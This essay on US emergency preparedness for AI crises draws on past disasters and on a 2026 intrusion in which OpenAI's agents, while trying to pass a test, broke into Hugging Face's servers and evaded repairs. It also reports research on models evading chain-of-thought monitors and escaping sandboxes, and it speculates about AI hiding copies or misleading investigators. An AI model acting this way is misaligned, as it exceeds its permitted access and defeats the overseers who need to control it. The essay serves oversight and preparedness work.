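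Its chair, Jay Clayton, would be involved in any case, because as director of national intelligence he heads the office that supplies intelligence under the cyber directive. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Intelligence chief Jay Clayton to lead White House cyber office* that Clayton also took temporary charge of that office in November; the nominee for national cyber director, Kirsten Davies, is awaiting Senate confirmation. The previous director, Sean Cairncross, had lost favour after clashing with other officials over AI security, according to *National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross leaving the government* (Geller, 2026). Sabin (2026) compared the turnover to musical chairs in *Trump's cyber leadership shake-up comes at a critical moment*.

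Giving one person several posts can prevent disputes, as it did in Louisiana when Thad Allen finally held both federal jobs. But the arrangement is temporary, and Clayton could not personally run the intelligence agencies, the cyber office and the task force through a long emergency. The deputies who would fill in for him need to know which decisions they can make.

CISA's absence could matter more. Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, reported on 2 November that the White House had left the agency out of its public discussions of the task force, and that experts warned the group could stumble without it when working with infrastructure operators. In a crisis, CISA would be the agency calling the hospitals, banks and utilities. It may be taking part privately, and the June order still gives it plenty of work. But the Crimson Contagion exercise showed how badly a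 response can start when the agency named as leader and the agency with the practical means have not settled their roles.

### The administration's case

The administration argues that regulation would slow American companies and that working with them is a better way to protect the country. According to the June order, close cooperation ensures that "the best and most secure technology is deployed rapidly" against threats. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that when the accord was signed, the vice president also praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) also objects to state AI laws, on the grounds that complying with many different rules is costly.

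Speed is a good argument for this approach. About two months after signing the accord, the six companies agreed on deadlines for their safety teams and auditors. In March 2022, Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents, but its main rule was still not in force in November 2026. Companies also know more than the government about their own models, so officials would need their help even if the law were much stricter.

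Because the accord is voluntary, a company can withdraw its help when it most wants to avoid scrutiny. Trump called the accord morally binding, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." At the Macondo well, BP answered officials' questions but did not volunteer information, even though federal law put the Coast Guard in charge. An AI company has fewer obligations under the accord than BP had.

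### When the companies told the government first

A recent case supports the administration's approach. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that unreleased models had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies made the discoveries separately and, according to their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), told the US government first. They did not name the algorithms and are withholding their methods. They also judged that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public.

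Three days before the announcement, the NSA had urged the most sensitive US networks to speed up their move to newer encryption. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) that American officials had also briefed Britain's cybersecurity agency, which confirmed the discovery was genuine. The US government therefore had time to check the findings, warn an ally and start protecting its own systems before the public or any attacker knew about them.

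But the companies had good reasons to cooperate. They had made an impressive discovery, nobody had been hurt, and neither was at fault. In the Hugging Face case, by contrast, OpenAI faced embarrassment and possible lawsuits, and California alleges that the company obstructed its investigation. The cryptography case shows that companies can warn the government early and discreetly, but it is weak evidence that they would do so after their own mistake.

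### Who has to be told?

Reporting laws are meant for cases in which a company would prefer to stay silent.

| Rule | Status in late 2026 | Deadline | Who receives the report | What the recipient must do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's frontier AI law | In force since January 2026 | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services; urgent reports go to a suitable public safety authority | Review the reports and, from 2027, publish an anonymised annual summary |
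| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Publish an annual report |
| Federal rule on cyber incidents | Awaiting White House approval | 72 hours; 24 hours for ransom payments | CISA | Analyse the reports and share them with other agencies |

None of these laws requires the recipient to step in. Suppose a developer's AI agents are taking over computers at a data centre in Texas, and the developer reports this to California's Office of Emergency Services. The office also coordinates the state's response to fires and earthquakes, so it knows how to raise an alarm. It may pass the report to federal officials but does not have to. If the danger is urgent, the developer has to work out for itself which authority to call.

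California's definition of a reportable incident is also narrow. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and nobody was hurt in the Hugging Face attack. A separate clause covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, but only if the deception occurs outside tests designed to provoke it and makes a catastrophe materially more likely. OpenAI's lawyers could have argued that neither clause covered the attack.

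Shorter deadlines would have made little difference in that case. OpenAI learned on 20 July that its agents were responsible and said so publicly the next day, well within 72 hours. The delay came earlier, between the first warnings in May and the discovery in July. A deadline that starts when a company understands what has happened does not make the company find out sooner.

The federal rule would reach far more organisations. *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules* (Poireault, 2026) cites an estimate of 316,000, including many hospitals, communications companies and defence contractors. They would have to keep records of a reported incident for two years, and CISA could subpoena information from those that failed to report. The government could not use the reports themselves as evidence in enforcement actions, a limit meant to encourage honesty.

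CISA missed its October 2025 legal deadline for finishing the rule. It sent the final version to the White House on 1 October 2026, and the White House was still reviewing it on 10 November, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026). Until the rule takes effect, a hospital attacked by AI agents can report the attack to CISA but does not have to.

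Large AI developers would probably fall under the rule too, because information technology is one of the sixteen sectors it covers. But Congress wrote the law for organisations that suffer attacks, so it is less clear whether a developer would have to report that its own model had attacked someone else. The victim might report the attack without knowing who was behind it, as Hugging Face did in July.

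### Who could order a shutdown?

The federal government has strong emergency powers over electricity. The Energy Secretary can order a power station to keep running during a shortage, whatever caused it. After the President declares a grid security emergency, the secretary can also order utilities to take steps to protect the grid. That second power covers deliberate attacks and solar storms, so it might not apply if a well-meaning operator's AI system made a mistake.

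No federal law gives an official similar power over AI developers. The closest equivalent may be a search warrant. In April 2021 a federal court allowed the FBI to access hundreds of privately owned computers in the United States that ran Microsoft email software and delete malicious code that hackers had left on them. Agents might remove a rogue AI program in the same way, but they would first have to find it, understand it and persuade a judge.

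California's governor can commandeer private property during a state of emergency and pay for it later. State law lists cyberterrorism as a possible cause of such an emergency. The power to commandeer property has not been tested against an AI company, and it would not extend to data centres in other states, where many of a Californian company's models may run.

In July, two days after OpenAI confirmed its role in the Hugging Face attack, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, proposed the AI Kill Switch Act. It would let federal officials order companies to shut down models that endanger human life or the economy. Under the bill, the Department of Homeland Security could intervene in a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a model does something risky that its developer did not intend, according to Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident,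 lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026).

The bill would finally name someone who could decide. The Department of Homeland Security is a reasonable choice because it includes both CISA and FEMA, though it would need staff who understand the models. Officials would also depend on the developer to explain what it had intended. An order to the developer would not stop copies of a model running on other people's computers.

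Lieu and Moran's proposal is still a bill. Separately, six House members from both parties proposed that the most powerful models undergo independent security audits, and Senator Mark Warner proposed that companies submit those models to the NSA for testing before release. Audits and testing could reduce the number of emergencies, but they would not give anyone the power to end one.

### No board to investigate afterwards

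From 2022 until January 2025, the government had a Cyber Safety Review Board that could have studied an AI attack. The board brought together federal officials and private security experts to investigate major hacking incidents and publish their findings. In its best-known report, in 2024, it found that Microsoft could have prevented a Chinese intrusion into government email accounts.

The board was weaker than the National Transportation Safety Board, which inspired it. It could not force anyone to give evidence, and some of its members worked for companies that competed with those under review. But it was independent enough to criticise one of the government's largest software suppliers by name.

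In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the members of all its advisory committees, including the Cyber Safety Review Board. This ended the board's investigation of Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking campaign against American phone companies. If the board had still been working eighteen months later, it might have examined how OpenAI's staff responded to the Hugging Face attack, which the outside investigators did not do. OpenAI could have refused to answer the board's questions, however. California can demand evidence in its lawsuit, but it is trying to prove a violation of the law, so OpenAI has a reason to say as little as possible.

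### What planners found

Researchers had pointed out many of these gaps before the attack. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil et al., 2024) examined how well the federal government could detect and respond to three threats: an AI system escaping human control, a foreign power stealing a powerful model, and users getting around a public model's safeguards to develop biological weapons. It found gaps and recommended improvements. Its account of federal agencies is now out of date, but its first scenario, an AI system escaping human control, has since happened on a small scale.

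*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025), by the research organisation RAND, examines how governments and developers could detect a loss of control, warn the right people and contain the system. It also recommends agreeing on what counts as a loss of control, which the United States has not done. The Hugging Face attack would probably meet the definition in the AI Kill Switch Act but not California's. A developer and two governments could therefore disagree about whether the same event was an emergency.

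RAND has also run an AI crisis exercise four times. The players' responses depended on whom they blamed for the attack. This is partly sensible, because the government has different tools for different culprits. It might threaten a hostile state with retaliation, send the FBI after a criminal gang, or ask an American company to switch off its model. But if officials wrongly blamed China for an attack by an American company's agents, they might start an international confrontation while the agents kept running.

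Four runs of a game cannot show what a real President would do, and players face no real consequences for bad choices. But the July attack suggests the problem is real, because Hugging Face did not know whose model had attacked it until OpenAI called. No agency was responsible for asking every frontier developer whether its models were involved. CISA or the FBI could do this now without a new law, using a list of contacts agreed in advance, though developers would be free not to answer.

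## Which failures would be worse in an AI crisis, and which reforms would carry over?

Of the four recurring failures, stalled information is the most likely to get worse in an AI crisis. The developer holds most of the evidence, its staff may not understand what their own model is doing, and the victims may not know whose model attacked them. Missed warnings and confused command would probably get worse too. It is harder to predict whether help between levels of government would be slower, because an AI attack would leave the roads open but could hit thirty states on the same day.

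The Hugging Face break-in was a mild emergency and only one case, so these predictions rest mainly on how each failure happens. For each prediction, the table gives an outcome that would refute it.

| Failure | Prediction for an AI crisis | Confidence | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information stalls | Much worse: officials would take longer to learn the cause than in a natural disaster that did similar harm | High | In most serious incidents, the developer identifies its own model and tells the government within a day of the first harm |
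| Warnings go unheeded | Worse: company staff would see signs of trouble and keep the system running | Moderate | Audits find that staff paused the system after nearly every alert that later proved serious |
| Nobody is clearly in charge | Worse: agencies and the developer would be unsure who could order a shutdown | Moderate | In a real incident or a surprise drill, one official gets a model stopped within hours and nobody disputes the order |
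| Help passes slowly | Slightly worse when there are victims in many states | Low | After a national attack, most victims who ask for technical help get it within two days |

### Evidence that only the developer holds

The cause of an AI crisis may be harder to see than the levee break at the 17th Street Canal during Katrina, which was visible to anyone nearby. Suppose an AI agent that orders a hospital's supplies starts copying patient records to an unknown server. The hospital can see the records leaving, the developer can see the agent's instructions, and a cloud company can see who rents the server. Until they share what they know, nobody can tell whether a criminal hijacked the agent, an employee gave it a careless instruction, or the model did this unprompted. Officials would not know whether to look for a suspect or ask the developer to switch off the model everywhere.

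Even developers are finding it harder to see what their models do. They commonly use one AI model to monitor another by reading its actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests how well this monitoring works on new models before release. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that let a monitor catch a misbehaving agent are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

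According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), newer models solve more hard problems without writing out their reasoning. They are also better at controlling what their written reasoning shows when asked. When testers told models to escape from weak simulated sandboxes (closed test environments), recent models were more likely than older ones to evade a monitor that could see only their actions. The models were following instructions, so the test measures what they can do, not how often they would try it on their own.

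OpenAI expects the trend to continue. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models with better initial training can reason more without writing anything down, and that later training can make models better at controlling what they write. The researchers call these abilities imperfect measures of how easy a model is to monitor, but they conclude that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their written reasoning. The alerts OpenAI set up after the break-in rely partly on that reasoning, so they could become less reliable with each new model.

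Officials would struggle to check a developer's account independently. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, found that expertise in advanced AI was concentrated in a handful of companies and that the government was trying to catch up. It also predicted that voluntary information-sharing would probably be insufficient as companies came to have more to lose by being open. The December warning about weak cryptography did not test that prediction, because the companies had little to lose in that case.

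### Thirteen hours, 72 hours and 15 days

In July, the agents took less than 13 hours to get from their first commands on Hugging Face's production servers to administrator access over several groups of those servers. Reporting laws set longer deadlines. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) compares several reporting deadlines, including those in the European Union's voluntary code for AI developers.

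| Event or deadline | Hours |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's new limit for showing that an alert is false before pausing the activity | 0.5 |
| Agents gain administrator access at Hugging Face | Under 13 |
| California: report of an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 |
| EU code: report of serious, irreversible disruption to critical infrastructure | 48 |
| Agents' whole stay inside Hugging Face's systems | About 60 |
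| New York: report of a safety incident | 72 |
| EU code: report of a serious cybersecurity breach | 120 |
| California: report of other critical incidents | 360 |

If both state laws had applied to the attack, the reports would have been due on 23 July in New York and 4 August in California, counting from 20 July, when OpenAI learned that its agents were responsible. Even if the deadlines had been counted from the agents' first command, New York's 72 hours would have ended about half a day after Hugging Face shut the agents out, and California's 15 days more than twelve days after.

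Reports on this timetable can help officials warn other companies and learn from the attack, but they arrive too late to help stop it. In the first hours, officials need a phone call from someone who merely suspects a problem. The FAA's open line for suspicious aircraft works this way, and a mistaken call usually wastes a few minutes. A similar line for AI companies would still depend on people calling promptly, and controllers were slow to call when Northwest Flight 188 went silent.

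The thirteen-hour figure is a single measurement from Hugging Face, which had capable security staff. Agents might move faster through a small water utility, or take much longer to spread from one organisation to another.

### A crisis in thirty states

An incident commander normally takes charge at the scene. In an AI crisis, the victims might be in thirty states, the developer in California and the model in a Texas data centre. No sheriff or fire chief would have an obvious claim to lead, and no federal agency has clear authority to make the developer stop running the model.

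Uncertainty about the culprit would worsen confusion over command, because the choice of lead agency depends partly on who is responsible. In July, the culprit was still uncertain for a week after the attack ended. But confused command is common in ordinary disasters too, so an AI crisis might be only a little worse, and the President could resolve much of the confusion by naming one leader on the first day.

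Victims could also get too little help because states might not lend each other staff. After a hurricane, states send crews to each other because most of them are undamaged. If AI agents attacked hospitals across the country, every governor would have reason to keep the state's cyber specialists at home. But much technical help can be given remotely. A specialist in Ohio could rebuild a server in Georgia the same afternoon if there was already an agreement on who would pay and who was liable for mistakes. Because remote help could offset the shortage, confidence in this prediction is low.

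### One flaw in seventy

By mid-November 2026, researchers had recorded more than 100,000 software flaws that year, over twice the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck credits most of the increase to AI, as the technology site Clubic reported in November, and found that attackers still exploit only about 1.4 per cent of flaws, or about 1,400. For each exploited flaw, defenders read about 70 notices of flaws that attackers haven't used.

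No organisation runs all the affected software. Suppose a hospital uses products that contain 2 per cent of the flaws. Its security team receives 2,000 notices, of which 28 concern flaws that attackers exploit. At 15 minutes each, one person would need 500 hours, or more than twelve working weeks, to read them all. Only seven of those hours would go on the 28 notices about exploited flaws. If the team has time for half the notices and picks them at random, it will miss about 14 of the 28.

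A filter would help, but less than its accuracy suggests. One that caught 90 per cent of the exploited flaws and wrongly flagged 5 per cent of the others would reduce the notices the team had to read from 2,000 to about 124. About 25 of those would be exploited flaws and 99, or four in five, would be false alarms. The filter would also miss three exploited flaws.

This is close to the false alarm ratio for tornado warnings, about 75 per cent. The comparison slightly overstates the share of notices that are false alarms, because a flaw that nobody exploits this year may still be worth fixing. But a team that has just dismissed 70 notices in a row could easily dismiss the next one. AI companies' on-call staff may face the same problem if they watch thousands of test agents whose odd behaviour is mostly harmless.

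AI could also reduce defenders' work by reading the notices and fixing the flaws. If it fixes flaws as fast as it finds them, people will have fewer warnings to deal with, and the prediction about missed warnings could be wrong.

### What would be easier than a hurricane

Responders would have some advantages that officials in New Orleans lacked. Only a few companies train the most capable models, so an official with the right phone numbers could ask all of them within an hour whether their agents were involved. Computer logs are also better than the records people keep during a flood. Hugging Face used its logs to reconstruct the attack within hours. Two weeks after shutting the agents out, the company published *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), which describes how the agents got in and gives examples of their commands.

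In an AI crisis, roads and phones would probably still work, so a lost telephone line would not delay a parish's request for help. The developer might also be able to switch off the model everywhere at once, which is not possible with a storm.

Each advantage has limits:

- **Few developers.** Anyone can download an openly released model, change it and run it without telling the company that made it. The company could then neither identify the attacker nor stop the model. But open models also help defenders, as one helped Hugging Face.
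- **Detailed logs.** Someone has to keep the records and be willing to share them, and an attacker may delete them. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, which draws on 25 expert interviews, examines whether more capable models could weaken investigations as well as monitoring.
- **Working roads and phones.** An attack on the power grid or the phone network would remove this advantage.
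- **Central shutdown.** A developer cannot switch off stolen copies on other people's computers, and may not even find all its own, as OpenAI discovered in July. A shutdown could also harm hospitals and businesses that had come to rely on the model.

An accident involving a model that runs only on its developer's computers could therefore be easier to stop than an oil spill. If agents had copied themselves to rented computers abroad, most of these advantages would be gone.

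### Two plans for crises that have not happened

Most published plans are about preventing an AI crisis. Mengesha (2026) argues in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that developers' safety policies concentrate on testing models and restricting their release, and say little about how companies and governments would respond together if those measures failed. A company that prepares for a shared emergency bears the cost alone while everyone benefits, so each company has reason to leave the work to others.

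Mengesha's remedy is a public registry. A government body would describe a set of possible crises, and AI developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and agencies would each file a plan for them. Each plan would state what triggers action, what the organisation would do and what resources it would commit. For example, a cloud company might plan to cut off a rogue agent only once the developer confirms that the agent is dangerous, while the developer plans to wait for the cloud company's evidence. Both companies would then be left waiting, even though each plan looks sensible alone. Someone comparing the two plans could spot this before a crisis.

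The proposal is untested, and Mengesha acknowledges that it could fail. Companies might file impressive plans they could not carry out, or lobby to keep awkward crises off the list. Officials might treat a full registry as proof that everyone was ready, although the Gulf states' signed oil spill plans did not mean they were ready in 2010.

In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) studied what a government would need to be able to do in an AI crisis. They collected 28 scenarios involving loss of control, biological weapons, cyber attacks and extreme concentrations of power, and varied features such as whether someone intended the harm to avoid choosing only familiar crises. They then listed 65 government capabilities, such as containing a model that is already in use. For each scenario, raters judged whether a capability would help,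 whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether the response would fail without it.

The team rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities, none of them more than twice, and did the rating itself. In this small sample:

- All but one of the 13 capabilities would need preparation before the crisis.
- In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 were indispensable, so a government that lacked any one of them would fail.
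- Governments could improvise more of the response to biological and cyber attacks, because existing agencies already do similar work.

The 12 out of 13 result is the least certain. It is the highest count for any loss-of-control scenario, and people imagining a crisis can easily overlook substitutes. Hugging Face, for example, found a substitute when commercial models refused to analyse the attack. Mengesha and colleagues say they are not strongly confident in their preliminary results.

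Their ranking of priorities is more useful. Coordinating institutions, at home and abroad, ranked near the top under most of the decision rules they tried. But when they counted only actions that would change the course of a crisis, mobilising institutions qualified in 4 per cent of scenarios, while containing a model in use came first with 32 per cent. If that holds up in a larger study, good coordination would help in most crises but would rarely end one without the power to stop the model. The same researcher led both projects, so neither is independent support for the other.

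### Reforms that could carry over

Oil spill law provides a model for a unified command that includes the AI developer. Engineers and officials would work from the same logs, which would reduce confusion over who is in charge and help information reach the people making decisions. Congress would have to give one federal official the final say, as the Coast Guard has in a spill. The developer would need to send someone who can stop a model without first calling the chief executive. The cloud company running the model should also take part.

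A company facing lawsuits might steer the response to protect itself, or volunteer as little information as BP did. The government could guard against this by keeping criminal investigators separate from the command and having its own experts on call. Some of these experts could come from rival developers, as Exxon and Shell engineers advised on BP's well, but they would need an agreement on trade secrets before the crisis.

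Sending aid before anyone requests it could carry over to an AI crisis. FEMA sent generators and water towards New York before Sandy arrived. In an AI attack, the government could similarly send technical teams, spare computers and clean copies of essential software as soon as the attack began to spread. This would shorten the handoff between levels of government, but it would require a trained reserve of specialists and money they could spend without waiting for a declaration.

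Computer networks, unlike staging areas, usually belong to someone who may not want government staff inside them. A hospital could reasonably worry about its patients' privacy, or that an outsider would break the system that runs its ventilators. Officials can send warnings and equipment without entering anyone's network. For help that requires access, hospitals and utilities could sign agreements in advance that say who may enter, what they may touch and who pays for mistakes.

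CNAS recommends regular joint exercises for government, companies and non-profit groups. To be useful, these should include the people who can overrule a plan, such as governors and chief executives. A drill could measure how long it takes to reach someone who can stop a model, and test whether the shutdown works. Drills would most directly address confusion over who is in charge, but they could also show staff which warnings to pass on.

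But the participants might rehearse the wrong crisis. As Mengesha and colleagues point out, an influenza pandemic topped Britain's official list of risks from 2008 to 2020, and British planners did not anticipate that people without symptoms would spread COVID-19. Varying the scenario each time would reduce this risk, and some skills, such as reaching the right person at night, are useful in any crisis. Without penalties, organisations may also ignore the problems a drill reveals. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can shut down a reactor over a failed drill, but no US agency can do the same to an AI developer.

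**Pre-authorised shutdown.** An automatic halt could stop harm before people agree on its cause. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, suggests using it mainly for accidents. When AI systems interact too fast for people to follow, a circuit-breaker can cut the connection and let operators restart quickly, much as exchanges pause trading. If a system is deliberately resisting control, Gruetzemacher prefers a planned series of steps, each approved by a person, because the system may adapt to the response.

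In the first hour, responders may not know which kind of incident they face. The agents in July were only trying to pass a test, but still got around OpenAI's repairs within a day or so. A circuit breaker that reset itself after 15 minutes would have given them another chance. An AI shutdown should therefore stay in force until a named person has evidence that the repair works and approves a restart.

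Automatic shutdowns are harder to justify the more systems they affect. Switching off a model that thousands of hospitals use could hurt patients. For the worst incidents, Gruetzemacher considers shutting down networks or even electricity, which could endanger people on life support. He also warns that a hostile system might leave dormant copies that restart when the power returns. Automatic shutdowns are best suited to laboratory tests and single services, where a false alarm does little harm. For anything larger, officials can agree in advance who may order a shutdown.

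**Independent investigation.** A permanent board, like the one that investigates plane crashes, could find out why staff dismissed a warning. That question was outside the scope that Wijk and colleagues had agreed on with OpenAI. The board would need legal power to demand records and question employees, and staff who could read company logs. Companies would have to preserve those logs.

Companies might object that the board's reports would teach attackers new methods and reveal trade secrets. The board could withhold technical details and still publish when staff saw each warning and how they responded. Speed is a harder problem, since a report that takes a year may describe a model nobody uses any more. An early account within a few weeks would help. The full report could still be useful later, because the reasons people ignore warnings change more slowly than the models do.

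### Are disasters a poor guide?

Floods and fires are a poor guide to how an AI system would behave. Unlike a hurricane, a capable AI system might adapt to the response by reading responders' messages, hiding copies of itself or misleading investigators. A system that escapes control might also keep spreading until someone stops it, whereas a storm passes after a few days.

The comparison with past disasters is more useful for predicting how people would behave. Officials were unsure of their roles in both hurricanes and a pandemic, and important information stalled inside OpenAI much as it had in Washington during Katrina. Whatever the hazard, these problems arise because separate organisations have to share information and agree on a decision under pressure, as they would in an AI crisis.

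The BP spill and the 2003 blackout are among the closer parallels to an AI crisis. In the spill, a private company understood the equipment better than its regulators did, and in the blackout, a software failure hid the danger from the people on duty. The September 11 attacks are a better guide to a crisis caused by an intelligent opponent. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents". Perrow argued that some accidents are inevitable in complex systems whose parts affect one another quickly, because nobody can foresee every combination of faults. Jackson expects AI agents to make such accidents more common as companies connect them to already complex systems.

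Jackson also compares AI incidents to fires, which may start small and spread or begin with a whole factory burning. China makes a broader comparison. According to Zhang and colleagues, its 2025 national emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. This lets Chinese officials build on an emergency system they already use, though it does not show that the comparison is right.

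Planners can go wrong by copying the details of existing emergency measures. A stockpile of water would do little against a rogue agent, and if an AI system were paused for only 15 minutes, as in a stock trading halt, it could restart while still dangerous. Responders facing a hostile system would also need things that hurricane plans do not cover, such as communications the system cannot read.
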